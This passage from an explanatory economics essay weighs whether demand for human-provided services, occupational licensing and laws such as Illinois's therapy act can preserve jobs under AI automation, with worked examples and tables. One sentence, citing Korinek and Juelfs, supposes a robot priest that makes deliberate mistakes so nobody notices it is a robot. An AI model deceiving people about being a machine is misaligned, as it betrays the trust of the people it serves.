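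The 44% is a premium for exclusivity, not for human labor itself, although Imas told Patel that people also valued the human-made print much more overall. Art is also the most favorable case for human labor, because many people want to know who painted a picture but hardly anyone asks who processed their insurance claim.

Whether people with this preference keep choosing humans as machines get much cheaper depends on whether they will pay a percentage more or a fixed amount more. Suppose a human tutor costs $50 an hour, and a machine tutor costs the same today but halves in price every two years. A parent who will pay at most 50% more for a human switches to the machine after a little more than a year, and one who will pay at most ten times as much switches in under seven. But some parents may put a fixed value on having a person there. If that value is $40 an hour, they switch once the machine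 costs less than $10, which takes between four and five years. If it is $60, they never switch, because even a free machine saves them only $50. Imas's figures are percentages of a single price, so we can't tell from them which kind of preference people have.

### Laws that require a person

Roughly a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational license, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They include nurses, electricians, lawyers and barbers. Legislators wrote most licensing rules to control which people may practice, without machines in mind.

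Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, one of the first laws to reserve work for humans explicitly because of AI. It limits therapy to licensed professionals and bars them from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. They may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counseling, so it wouldn't stop a church from using AI to counsel people, although clergy are among the workers Americans least want to replace.

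How many jobs a law protects depends on what it requires a person to do. If it requires only a signature, very few people may be enough. Suppose a doctor reads 50 scans a day, then a machine takes over the reading but a doctor must still sign each report. At ten seconds per signature, one doctor can sign 2,880 reports in an eight-hour day, which is the legally required work of nearly 58 doctors. The Illinois act protects far more work because a therapist has to hold the conversation herself, which takes the whole session.

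*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) describes a pure version of the signature case, in which an economy needs a worker to press the machines' on-switch every morning and any further labor adds very little. Human work is still essential in that economy, but the wage is too low to live on.

A state can also repeal its ban, Congress can override it, and customers can get around it by using a service in another state or country. A ban is more likely to last where most voters find the machine repugnant than where they only doubt its competence, so it protects therapists more reliably than drivers. Machines could replace elected politicians only if the politicians voted for it or the public changed the constitution.

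### How a small sector could employ many people or few

Imagine an economy roughly the size of the United States, with a total income of $30 trillion a year and 150 million people who want to work. Machines produce everything except the services that customers will accept only from a person. The number of jobs is then the amount people spend on those services divided by what each worker earns:

| Total income | Share spent on human work | Annual pay | Jobs |
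|---|---|---|---|
| $30 trillion | 1% | $60,000 | 5 million |
| $30 trillion | 20% | $60,000 | 100 million |
| $300 trillion | 1% | $60,000 | 50 million |
| $300 trillion | 1% | $600,000 | 5 million |

If machines have made the economy ten times richer and pay hasn't risen with it, a sector that takes 1% of spending can employ a third of the people who want work. If pay also rises tenfold, the sector employs no more people than before.

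Competition would probably push pay down, since 145 million people in the first row have no job. If all 150 million shared the $300 billion, each would earn $2,000 a year. Korinek and Juelfs make the same point more generally about jobs that go to humans merely because they are human, which they call "nostalgic." They think enough of these jobs could keep wages above subsistence, but if too few survive, people will still find work and won't earn enough to live on.

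Jobs kept for people also depend on customers having money to spend. Patel pointed out that human performers and carers spend part of their income on machine-made goods, while machines don't buy human services. Suppose the owners of machines spend $100 on human services, and the people they pay spend half of what they earn on one another's services. Total earnings from human work are then $100 + $50 + $25 and so on, or $200. If they spend only a tenth on one another, the total is $111. Both totals depend on the owners' initial $100. Korinek and Juelfs therefore make nostalgic jobs conditional on people having enough income, from capital as well as labor, to buy what other people offer. A society that taxes the owners of machines and pays everyone a basic income would probably support more human jobs than one that leaves the money with a few owners, because many households together want more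 services such as haircuts than a few do.

### Whether the demand would last

Imas expects a large "relational sector," his name for work in which the human is part of what the customer values. He bases this on how spending changes as people get richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. The money saved on food went to manufactured goods and then to services. He cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend disproportionately on dining out, entertainment and education. If AI makes everything else cheap, Imas argues, ordinary households will do the same.

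Trammell agrees that this could happen and gives a model in which it does. In one version, each person's satisfaction is

N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services. N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods could ever provide. Human services stay fixed at L = 1, because the number of people doesn't grow, while K keeps rising. Prices follow the value of one more unit of each. The share of spending that goes to human work then depends on whether anyone invents new machine-made goods, which raises N:

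| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Human share with no new goods (N stays at 1) | Human share if new goods keep pace (N = K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |

If no new goods are invented, people soon have so much of everything machines make that they hardly value more of it, and they spend nearly all their money on work done by other people. With enough new goods, they never reach that point. Trammell expects something closer to the second case. He writes that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead we invented cars and smartphones, and the share we spend on singers is still close to zero. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth,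 because rivals kept bringing out new drinks.

Imas and Trammell disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Imas compares rich and poor households today, which have the same goods available to them. Trammell, in a comment on Imas's essay, replies that we can't use this to predict what people will buy once there are new goods, any more than we could predict a modern American's spending from that of a rich man in medieval England. His point is that the rich have favored human-made things for centuries, but whole societies haven't moved in that direction as they became richer. This seems right about the very long run, but Imas claims only that the relational sector will remain substantial, and he accepts that labor's share of income may fall.

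Trammell and Imas also count different jobs. Trammell points out that the arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of the US economy, and its wages less than 0.6%. Imas considers performers the wrong example and includes education, care, hospitality and therapy, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans. Trammell's figure is too low as a measure of the demand for human contact, since it leaves out nurses and teachers. Imas's is surely too high, because most of those 50 million people have their jobs at least partly because machines can't yet do them.

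Imas told Patel that a job can survive even if customers want a human for just one part of it. A machine might handle the insurance forms and choose the treatment while a doctor delivers the diagnosis and comforts the patient. If that part takes a fifth of a doctor's time today, the same number of patients would need only a fifth as many doctors, unless doctors spent five times as long on it with each patient. Many patients would like the extra time, but somebody would have to pay for it.

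Korinek and Juelfs doubt that the preference for human workers will last. They suggest that a robot priest could understand people better than a human priest and make occasional deliberate mistakes so that nobody notices it is a robot. Such deception would be much easier in an online counseling session than on a football field. Imas expects some people to find work certifying that a human made something, but this would help only buyers who care enough to check. Korinek and Juelfs also ask why anyone would insist on human judges if artificial ones were more accurate and more humane, or on human drivers if they killed far more people than automated ones did. A preference for human workers will be harder to defend when it leads to deaths than when it only costs money.

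The time a human service takes may matter more than its price, because someone who spends an evening with a human storyteller can't spend it on whatever machines offer. Trammell thinks people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't take a ride with a human driver even for free, and that much human work could lose its customers in this way, whatever the wage. This objection is strong for entertainment but weaker for care, where people may want to spend the time with someone who loves or knows them.

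People who grow up with good machine tutors and carers may also not share their parents' objections. Friis and Riley can't test this, because they asked today's adults to imagine machines that nobody has lived with. Employers may not wait for attitudes to change. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity, the sociologist Allison Pugh found that automation and the drive for efficiency are already eroding what she calls connective labor, the work of making another person feel seen. She studied physicians and chaplains, among others, whose jobs consist largely of the human contact that customers are thought to want.

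Some people may keep working even if hardly anyone needs them to. Korinek and Juelfs note that work provides structure, purpose and meaning, so people with enough income from other sources might choose to work for very low pay. A carpenter who lives on a basic income and sells one chair a month to a neighbor still has an occupation. Economists might reasonably ignore her when they measure employment, but a world with such carpenters hasn't reached actual full automation.
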